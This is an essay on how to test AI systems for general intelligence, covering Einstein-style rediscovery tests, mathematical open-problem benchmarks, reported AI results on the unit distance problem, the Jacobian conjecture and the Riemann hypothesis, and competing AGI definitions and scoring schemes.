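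Hints meant to help a weak model can give away the answer. Hla's prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator. A physicist in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space sees dropped objects meet the floor exactly as they would on Earth, which is roughly the equivalence principle. If the model had then produced general relativity, the prompt would have supplied the hardest part. Its failure even with this hint suggests that it lacked more basic skills in physics.

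Hints are easy to give by accident. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against an inadvertent "guiding hand", but one of their examples of neutral guidance is asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation is a consequence of special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and physicists first measured it in the 1930s, so the request reveals that time depends on motion. The research assistants could also make the task easier. Astronomers in 1911 could in principle have photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse to see whether gravity bent their light. A system that asked for this result would get it in advance, whereas Einstein had to wait until 1919.

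Hindsight also affects the choice of problem. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried and failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* notes that many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and assumed that something was hiding its effects. Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink just enough to cancel the expected signal. Textbooks often present the experiment as the end of the ether. An examiner who tells the system that the experiment contradicts the ether is giving it Einstein's interpretation of the result.

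Knowing when to give up a theory is a large part of such a discovery. By the 1830s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet, and discovered Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which did not exist. General relativity eventually explained the discrepancy. A system that always rejected the old theory would be right about Mercury and wrong about Uranus, but a test made up only of famous revolutions would reward it every time. The committee could guard against this by including problems like Uranus's orbit, which scientists solved within the existing theory.

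虎嗅网 goes further and argues that current AI could not pass. In its view, AI could spot contradictions in old physics and generate many explanations, but it would not question the assumption of absolute time, recognise which strange hypothesis deserved years of work, or feel driven to pursue the question. The lack of drive concerns motive more than ability, and an examiner can supply a goal. Choosing among hypotheses seems more important, and the procedure tests for it as long as a system can't submit a thousand theories and let the experts find the right one.

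### What a pass or a fail would show

Hassabis treats the Einstein test as a test of AGI. Benrimoh and colleagues present it in their article as a test of whether AI can produce transformative science. In the preprint, they called this ability a significant feature of superintelligence, because a machine that had it would match the highest intellectual achievements of the past.

Their labels suit the test better than his. Einstein had general intelligence before he discovered general relativity, and so did all the physicists who never discovered it. Almost everyone would fail the test, so failing it can't show that a system lacks general intelligence. A stricter definition requires a general system to be able to do whatever the best human minds have done. Under that definition, failure would be stronger evidence that a system isn't general, but no single person, including Einstein, meets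 it.

A pass could be strong evidence that a system is general, even though very few general systems would achieve it. But because real successes would be so rare, the controls against leaks would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose that a general system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rediscovering relativity, a narrow one has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and we initially think a system is 10% likely to be general. A pass raises that probability to about 92%, while a failure leaves it almost unchanged. Now add a 1% chance, for either kind of system, that leaked text or a careless hint gives the answer away. Most passes would then come from leaks or hints, and a pass would raise the probability only to about 11%.

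A narrow system might also be more likely to pass than these numbers imply. A program specialised in theoretical physics could find the equations of general relativity and still be useless at biology. Reproducing discoveries in several fields, such as evolution as well as relativity, would make a narrow system a less plausible explanation.

### Zahavy's argument that language models can't make the jump

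Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks current language models would fail the test because they lack a kind of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. Suppose heavy rain always floods a certain cellar. Deduction is predicting a flood from that rule and a forecast of heavy rain. Induction is inferring the rule from many floods that followed heavy rain. Abduction is seeing a flooded cellar and proposing an explanation, which may be rain or, if the night was dry, a cause nobody had considered.

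Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and Newton's theory fitted almost everything. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers attributed it to a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction works out the consequences of axioms, so it can't supply the axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have reached them by an abductive jump, and thinks he did so by imagining physical sensations, such as those of a person in an accelerating elevator.

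Zahavy grants that language models could plausibly notice that the constant speed of light in electromagnetic theory conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He thinks they could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and could in principle catch the error that delayed Einstein by two years. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains that he also accepts that they can perform ordinary abduction, as when a doctor picks the disease that best fits a set of symptoms. He denies only that they can perform "manipulative abduction", which means experimenting with a mental model of the world to invent a cause that nobody has yet described.

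If Zahavy is right, Hassabis's two dates test different things. A model with a 1911 cut-off could find the equivalence principle in Einstein's published work, so it would mainly need deduction to derive general relativity, which Zahavy thinks is within reach. Testing whether a model can make the jump itself would require a cut-off before 1907.

As a remedy, Zahavy proposes world models, which simulate an environment and let an AI act in it. He cites Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates scenes that respond to actions. He says that to repeat Einstein's thought experiment, a system must be able to cut the elevator's cable and see what happens, not just watch a video of an elevator.

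### What would count against Zahavy

The argument about induction applies to how a model trains, and much less to what the trained model can do. Someone can ask the trained model to look for unexplained coincidences in physics, even if they cause no prediction error. One such coincidence in Newton's theory was that the mass that makes an object hard to accelerate equals the mass that gravity acts on. The theory gave no reason for this, though by Einstein's time experimenters had confirmed it to about one part in a billion. Einstein said that the equivalence principle gave this "peculiar experimental law" a deep physical meaning, so he did have an observation to explain.

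Zahavy's evidence that the jump needs bodily experience comes mainly from Einstein's descriptions of his own thinking. Even if those descriptions are accurate, they don't show that bodily experience is the only way to make the jump. A few sentences are enough to describe the elevator thought experiment, and a model's training text contains many accounts of what falling feels like. Since Zahavy wrote, GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules of almost all the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying actions and watching the results, although it received the screen as codes in text. That is a form of thinking by doing, but the games don't require concepts as new as curved spacetime.

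*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) comes closer to Einstein's task by having language models experiment in invented universes. In one of these, an agent released probes, measured how they accelerated, and correctly inferred that gravity weakened in proportion to distance instead of the square of distance. It explained this by applying a known theorem to a two-dimensional world, but the judge gave the explanation only 4 points out of 10. The agent did infer an unfamiliar law from experiments, but it adapted physics it already knew.

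A text-only model would provide clearer evidence against Zahavy if it proposed the equivalence principle from writings before 1907, with no leaks of later material and no hint about elevators. Developers could also compare two otherwise identical models, only one of which has a world model to experiment with. If the text-only model did equally well, simulated experience would not be what such models lack. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't settle the matter, because Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and allows that mathematicians' intuitions may have another source.

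### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Zahavy also cites an experiment in which a network predicted the motion of planets without learning the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on examples of the gravitational force on each planet and had it predict the forces elsewhere.

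Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂ ÷ r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues used software to find the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. They got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the software recovered Newton's law every time.

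The comparison was somewhat unfair because a planet's own mass has hardly any effect on its orbit, so the orbits contained little information about one of the quantities in the formula. But they did contain the distances, and the network still failed to use them consistently. 张 reports that one of the researchers, Sendhil Mullainathan, thinks AI models can't yet infer general laws from sparse data. The experiment shows that a model can make excellent predictions without learning the law. It is weaker evidence about language models, because this network was trained only on coordinates and could not consider a hypothesis in words.

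In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the network's design and fixed it with three changes. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

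The third change was to give the network only the most recent positions. Suppose a planet's last two positions along a line were 0 and 10. Without any force, the next would be 20. If it is 19, gravity accounts for the difference of 1. A network given only the last few positions therefore has to learn about the force to predict well. When Liu and colleagues gave it a long history, it instead fitted an ellipse to the whole path, much as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton.

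This shows that such networks can represent Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues describe their changes as simple and general, but they knew in advance that in Newton's physics the next position depends only on the last two. In an Einstein test, the developers would have to choose the design without knowing what kind of law the system should find.

### Hiding the terms instead of the dates

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the usual technical terms, and ask language models to reconstruct the solutions. This test doesn't need old text, so examiners can use the strongest current models, and a failure is less likely to come from a shortage of training text.

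But the answers are still in the training data, and a model may recognise a discovery from its structure. Suppose a puzzle describes travellers who always measure the same speed for a certain messenger, however fast they are moving. A modern model would probably recognise special relativity, translate the puzzle back into physics and recite the answer. Examiners could ask the model to name the discovery behind each puzzle and discard the puzzles it recognises, though it might still draw on a memory without naming the source. A pass would at least show that the model can apply a known idea in an unfamiliar setting, which is useful but much less than making the discovery.

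Examiners can also test a model on a discovery that scientists have made but not yet published. Benrimoh and colleagues mention an AI system that received only introductory information about a problem in microbiology and reached the same hypothesis as researchers whose findings were still unpublished. This approach lets examiners use a current model and check its answer against a known result, provided that the researchers' earlier papers had not already pointed to that result.

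## Solved open problems as evidence of general intelligence

An open problem has no known solution for a model to copy. In mathematics, an examiner can also check a proposed solution without a reference solution, often by using a computer program. Developers can enter their strongest model because this test, unlike the Einstein test, doesn't require them to restrict the training text to old books.

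An AI system that solves an open problem may still have learned the techniques in training, perhaps from a field whose specialists never looked at the problem. Some problems are open only because few people have tried them. To interpret a success, an examiner needs to know how hard people had tried to solve the problem, how often AI systems fail on similar problems, and how much of the solution came from people.

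### An organised set of open problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, launched the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems in July 2026, after a pilot earlier that year. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems, and three others, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, review them. A problem qualifies only if it is at least ten years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it. The reviewers sort the problems into four tiers, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough", which means a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

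A computer must also be able to check the solution. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can check a proposed matrix almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, so nobody can find a solution by trying them all.

Most of the problems ask for an object of this kind, because a program can check an object more easily than a proof that none exists. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially well suited to such problems. It estimates that 10% to 40% of them have no solution. It retires each problem once someone solves it and does not report percentage scores.

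The benchmark had 50 problems at the end of July. AI had already solved one during the pilot, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. It was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and had tried several times to prove. Epoch AI later removed the problem, judging in hindsight that it was not notable enough. That judgment may be right, but the problem may also have seemed less notable because it had been solved.

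In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a team of three people and Claude reported a solution. It marked another problem, about a polynomial whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, as solved by humans. The people who solved it had used AI, but one of them said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. By September, Epoch AI had seen several such cases and added the label "human + AI".

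AI companies' internal experiments have produced the most impressive results, but Epoch AI says the companies have disclosed little about those experiments. Without a count of the failures, nobody can tell how often a model succeeds. Epoch AI therefore runs models openly on 68 of Paul Erdős's problems, normally with a budget of $300 per problem.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, but a square grid can give many more. In a grid with unit spacing, two points a columns and b rows apart are at distance √(a² + b²). To get more pairs, we choose a number that is a sum of two squares in several ways, then shrink the grid until points whose distance was the square root of that number are one unit apart.

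For example, 65 is 1 + 64 and also 16 + 49. Counting both orders and all signs gives 16 steps of length √65 from any grid point. That makes about 8n pairs if the grid is large enough to ignore its edges. With 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, there are 32 steps and about 16n pairs. Each extra prime factor of the right kind doubles the number of pairs but requires a larger grid.

The number of pairs per point therefore grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could substantially improve on this growth rate, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

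In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) pairs one unit apart. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, contains a simplified proof and the reactions of nine mathematicians.

The proof treats each grid point as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Other number systems have their own version of these numbers. Each system has a degree, which is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers (two for the system containing a + bi). The natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to pick another system and use more and more primes in it. Will Sawin shows that this gives the same growth as the grid in every fixed system, so a mathematician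 who tried it would have seen no reason to continue.

The model instead fixed the primes and let the degree grow. In a system of high degree d, one ordinary prime can split into many factors, and each factor offers a choice in building a step of length 1. The choices multiply, so the number of steps grows like g^d for some number g. Other properties of the system reduce g, but a theorem from the 1960s by Golod and Shafarevich provides systems in which g stays above 1. The number of points grows like C^d, and the number of pairs like (C × g)^d, so the exponent is

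log(C × g) ÷ log C = 1 + log g ÷ log C

This exponent exceeds 1 by an amount that does not depend on d. If C were 100 and g were 2, the exponent would be about 1.15. In the simplified proof, the excess is only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture.

People chose the problem, and the model found the proof without further help. OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to improve the presentation. The outside mathematicians checked the proof, and Sawin noticed that one prime was enough where the model had used many.

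Alon and colleagues disagree about how original the construction was. Arul Shankar credits the model with an original and ingenious idea, and says most of its written reasoning went into looking for a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found a counterexample with similar effort, but that nobody had a reason to assemble that group. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself and thought of raising the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic". He warns that a proof always looks more obvious once it is finished.

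### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. Suppose that a map is locally invertible, meaning that near any point, different inputs give different outputs. The conjecture says that no two inputs anywhere can then give the same output. With one complex variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial whose slope is never zero is a straight line. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three variables:

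F(x, y, z) = (p, q, r), where

p = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
r = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The standard test for local invertibility is that a map's Jacobian determinant is never zero. This map passes, since its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

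In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains why a blind search would be very unlikely to find this map. Three polynomials of this size have only 360 coefficients between them, but about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel.

Tao also describes a geometric explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from t − 1 and (t − 2)(t − 3), or from either of two other splits, so three inputs give the same output. But a very small change to the cubic barely moves its roots, so you can still tell which one came from the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore locally invertible, as long as the two factors share no root and you fix how they are scaled.

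The inputs still have to form ordinary three-dimensional space, and pairs of polynomials usually don't. Tao shows that they do if you keep only the pairs whose product has a particular coefficient equal to 1. He calls this a miracle and says he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program. It reports that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the counterexample.

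Multiplying polynomials is school algebra, so the original steps were seeing that it could refute the conjecture and finding the slice of pairs that works. But the explanation came after the map, so it doesn't show that Claude used the geometric idea to find the map. A clever search through maps with helpful symmetries might have produced the same formula.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that a standard formula predicts the number of primes below X with an error of roughly √X. For X equal to one trillion, the error would be on the order of a million in a count of about 38 billion. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

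*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he had the two of them work on how to combine two quite different ideas, which they already had in a simplified setting, and guided them to the corresponding setting for the real problem. By his account, Claude then "far outpaced" him.

In one step, Claude found a substitute for part of an older argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had proved an analogue of the hypothesis by counting roots with multiplicity, which counts a repeated root more than once. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, and Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. A sum of length X would need √X of them, or 1,000 for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

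They released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Within a week, Claude and a group at Anthropic had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

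A version that people can follow is taking longer. The 265-page guide that Rubinstein drafted with AI help in November still relied on the Lean code for 13 statements without proving them itself. Mathematicians know the argument is correct, but they will find it hard to say how many of its ideas are new until they can read all of it.

### New concepts or old ones recombined

Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Sparks study of GPT-4 at Microsoft, now leads OpenAI's work in mathematics. Although he has an obvious interest in describing the unit distance proof as original, he says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". In July, Epoch AI also said that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques.

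Bloom pictures mathematical knowledge as a spiky shape with many gaps between the spikes. In comments for Epoch AI, he says AI has been very good at filling the gaps by connecting existing ideas. He thinks the large open question is whether AI can push the boundary outward by inventing techniques.

Timothy Gowers suggests that the difficulty of a proof is roughly the length of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. This resembles Chollet's generalisation difficulty, with the expert in place of the starting system. Gowers thinks three hints would take an expert a long way towards the unit distance proof: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related theorem about distances would need much longer hints.

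An expert who lacks a hint of k bits can instead try all 2^k possibilities. A machine might manage the million or so possibilities for 20 bits, but 60 bits gives about 10^18. Exhaustive search can therefore replace a short hint but not a long one, so a system that finds a proof without the long hint an expert would need must be good at choosing what to try. Nobody has calculated hint lengths for real proofs, and Gowers says he is "speculating wildly".

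When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Romik, writing for Epoch AI in July, expected AI breakthroughs for at least the next year to be fairly short and mostly counterexamples or rare objects. Four months later, AI produced a very long proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the early work, so the result was not fully autonomous, but it is strong evidence that AI can do more than find counterexamples.

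The argument doesn't settle whether AI can invent concepts. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of Stepanov's, which supports the view that AI recombines existing ideas. But he was also amazed by Claude's suggestions, and a method that extends an old argument to a setting where it had never worked may deserve to count as new. Human discoveries can also be hard to classify, since Einstein's formula for time was already in use when he gave it a new meaning.

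As with the Einstein test, the dispute matters less for general intelligence than for mathematics, because most people never invent a mathematical concept, and a system that did so only in number theory would still be narrow.

### From depth to breadth

A system that is usually wrong can still solve mathematical problems if a checker rejects its bad ideas. If each idea has a 0.5% chance of working, a system that tries 1,000 independent ideas has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. Doctors and managers have no such checker, so an adviser who was right 0.5% of the time would be useless to them. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood adds that it is often easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

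The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise to anything people can definitely test, including AI research. That would cover much of science and engineering. But he is predicting what developers could train future systems to do. The proof doesn't show that the system that found it can already do those things.

The same models' results on other tasks are better evidence of breadth. Claude Fable 5, which Alpöge used on the Jacobian conjecture, also scored 89.2% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But success in one area doesn't guarantee success in another. Two months after OpenAI announced the unit distance result, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. However, the unit distance result came from a different model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was partly due to its harness.

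A discovery shows how hard a problem a system has managed to solve, but generality also depends on how well the system does on the easy tasks where it is weakest. A model might make one great discovery and still fail at half of ordinary office work.

Kelly and other Google researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling and hide its floor. Humanity's First Exam, which they published in November 2026, tries to measure the floor with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% on the exam's stricter measure, consistency across repeats and variants.

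Those figures probably understate the floor in everyday use, because the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. Easy questions chosen at random would contain fewer traps. People also make careless mistakes, so a fair comparison would measure how consistently they answer the same variants.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. Such errors are weak evidence against general intelligence, since a blind mathematician can't read a chart either. If the same share applied to the 14% of questions on which the best models were inconsistent, only about 4% of all questions would involve some other weakness, such as faulty reasoning. The visual failures still matter as much as any others to an employer who wants a system to read charts or inspect parts.

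Ideally, the same system would take both kinds of test under the same conditions. The unit distance proof came from an internal OpenAI model, which Kelly and colleagues presumably could not test. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis and could redirect it when it went wrong, whereas a model taking the exam has to answer alone.

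## Choosing in advance which abilities count

An examiner who tests for general intelligence by looking for a new ability has to decide when to name the ability. If the examiner names it before the test, developers can train for it, and a pass may stop being good evidence of general intelligence. In the first section's worked example, when a narrow system's chance of passing rose from 3% to 30%, the probability that a system that passed was general fell from 77% to 25%.

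If nobody names the ability until the results are in, people can choose the results that suit them. Suppose a narrow system has a 3% chance of showing each of 100 impressive abilities, independently of the others. It has a 95% chance of showing at least one (1 − 0.97^100), so an enthusiast who picks out that ability afterwards has learned almost nothing about whether the system is general. Similarly, a general system with an independent 97% chance of passing each of 100 easy tasks has a 95% chance of failing at least one, and a sceptic can then call that task essential.

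### Standards that changed after a machine met them

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that played only chess would ever be able to beat everyone at it. He thought the programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence" and as temperamental as people.

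IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Šprogar (*AGITB*, 2025) observes that people quickly reinterpreted the win as a triumph of brute-force computation, and warns that if standards keep moving like this, we may fail to recognise general intelligence when it arrives.

Dropping chess was reasonable, though. Hofstadter had assumed that a narrow system couldn't win, but Deep Blue was narrow and won. The chance of a narrow system passing turned out to be close to 1 rather than 0, so the test lost its value. Nobody had to redefine intelligence to see this, because anyone could check that Deep Blue couldn't even play checkers.

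Researchers later called some problems "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need general intelligence to solve them. Translation was a standard example, but specialised programs became good enough at it for everyday use. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of common sense built from sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to identify what is too big. They designed the questions to be hard to answer using statistics about text. By 2019 a language model could answer about 90% of them correctly, but its developers had designed it to classify text, and it couldn't hold a conversation.

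In each of these cases, critics could point to a narrow system that had passed. Changing the standard is much harder to defend when the only objection is that the machine succeeded by computation. Someone who dismisses the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis for that reason would have dismissed any other AI proof too, so no result could have changed their mind.

Without an agreed standard for AGI, people who disagree about whether it exists can both cite true facts. Some people said that Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd agrees that such models beat nearly everyone at some tasks, but replies that they were worse than almost all humans at others, such as managing a project for more than a couple of days. Several groups have tried to settle such arguments by listing the abilities that count.

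### Ten domains from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and those into dozens of narrow ones.

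The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. For each domain, Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples but don't supply a fixed set of questions. An evaluator can use the best tests available at the time and grade the answers by hand. The table shows how many percentage points, out of 10, two models earned in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
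| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storage because they could not retain what they learned from one session to the next. A typical storage question is what the user discussed with somebody yesterday. Both also lost points on retrieval for inventing facts.

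The project's website gives scores only for these two models. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with an agent harness would do better, especially on memory, but still score below 100%. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

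A published list makes it harder to change the standard later, but the weights are debatable. The reasoning domain includes "adaptation", which means working out unstated rules from feedback and is close to what the ARC-AGI-3 games test. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which is worth one percentage point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

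Developers could also train their models specifically for the tasks on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and trying similar but distinct ones to detect whether a model was trained on the test. Evaluators can do this because the list specifies tasks rather than questions. But they have to choose the questions and judge the answers, so two evaluators could give the same model different scores. An evaluator who already has a view about the model could choose questions that support it.

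### When one domain is zero

A system that scores 80 out of 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an average of 72, the same as a system that scores 72 in every domain. If the zero is for long-term memory, the first system would be useless for much ordinary work, but the average doesn't show this. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend reporting all ten scores with the total.

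Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes how the scores combine. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of all n scores multiplied together, which is 0 for the first system and still 72 for the second. Raising the first system's weakest score from 0 to 10 would increase its ordinary average from 72 to 73, but its geometric mean from 0 to 65.

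Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, not 57%.)

In practice, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works. The published results are consistent with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With that floor, the geometric mean in the example is 21 instead of 0, and with a floor a thousand times smaller it would be 10. GPT-5's published geometric mean of 16 also comes from this substitution. These numbers depend heavily on a constant that is unrelated to the system being tested.

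Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% depending on the version, are closer to the measure's 24% than to 58%. But the ARC-AGI-2 scores are for grid puzzles, while the 24% is an average over ten domains, so the percentages measure different things. With so many benchmarks available, it is easy to find one that gives a similar number.

Making the overall score zero whenever the score for one ability is zero is also a problem. A blind person would score close to zero on visual processing, so a strict geometric mean would rate that person as having almost no general intelligence. But some weaknesses matter more than others, and people can often work around them.

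### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

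Burnell and colleagues' procedure has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a range of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent group audits the tasks and results. The evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they report what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to report uncertainty, because a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

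This specifies the human comparison better than Hendrycks and colleagues do, but it came without results. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only of hypothetical systems, and many of the tests did not exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

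One of the hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten faculties. If scores on the faculties followed a normal distribution and each pair had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would do the same. A system that scored slightly below the median on one faculty could still be as general as most people, so a lower minimum, such as the tenth percentile on every faculty, would be a fairer test of generality.

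### Whether a human list fits a machine

Human intelligence tests can be short because people's abilities tend to go together. A person who can do calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, so testers don't need to check. GPT-5, by contrast, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about hiring. Employers test for specialist skills because they can assume adult applicants share basic ones, but they can't assume this about an AI system.

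The same test can also measure different things in people and machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles, measures reasoning in people with normal sight. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text instead of pictures, so a large part of their difficulty was visual. Prunty and colleagues add that established psychological tests are often small and probably in the training data. A model may pass a test of understanding other minds because its training data contained many similar stories.

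Researchers also disagree about which human abilities make sense to measure in machines. Working memory and processing speed together make up 20% of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, but Zhou and colleagues say that these two abilities are not very informative about AI systems.

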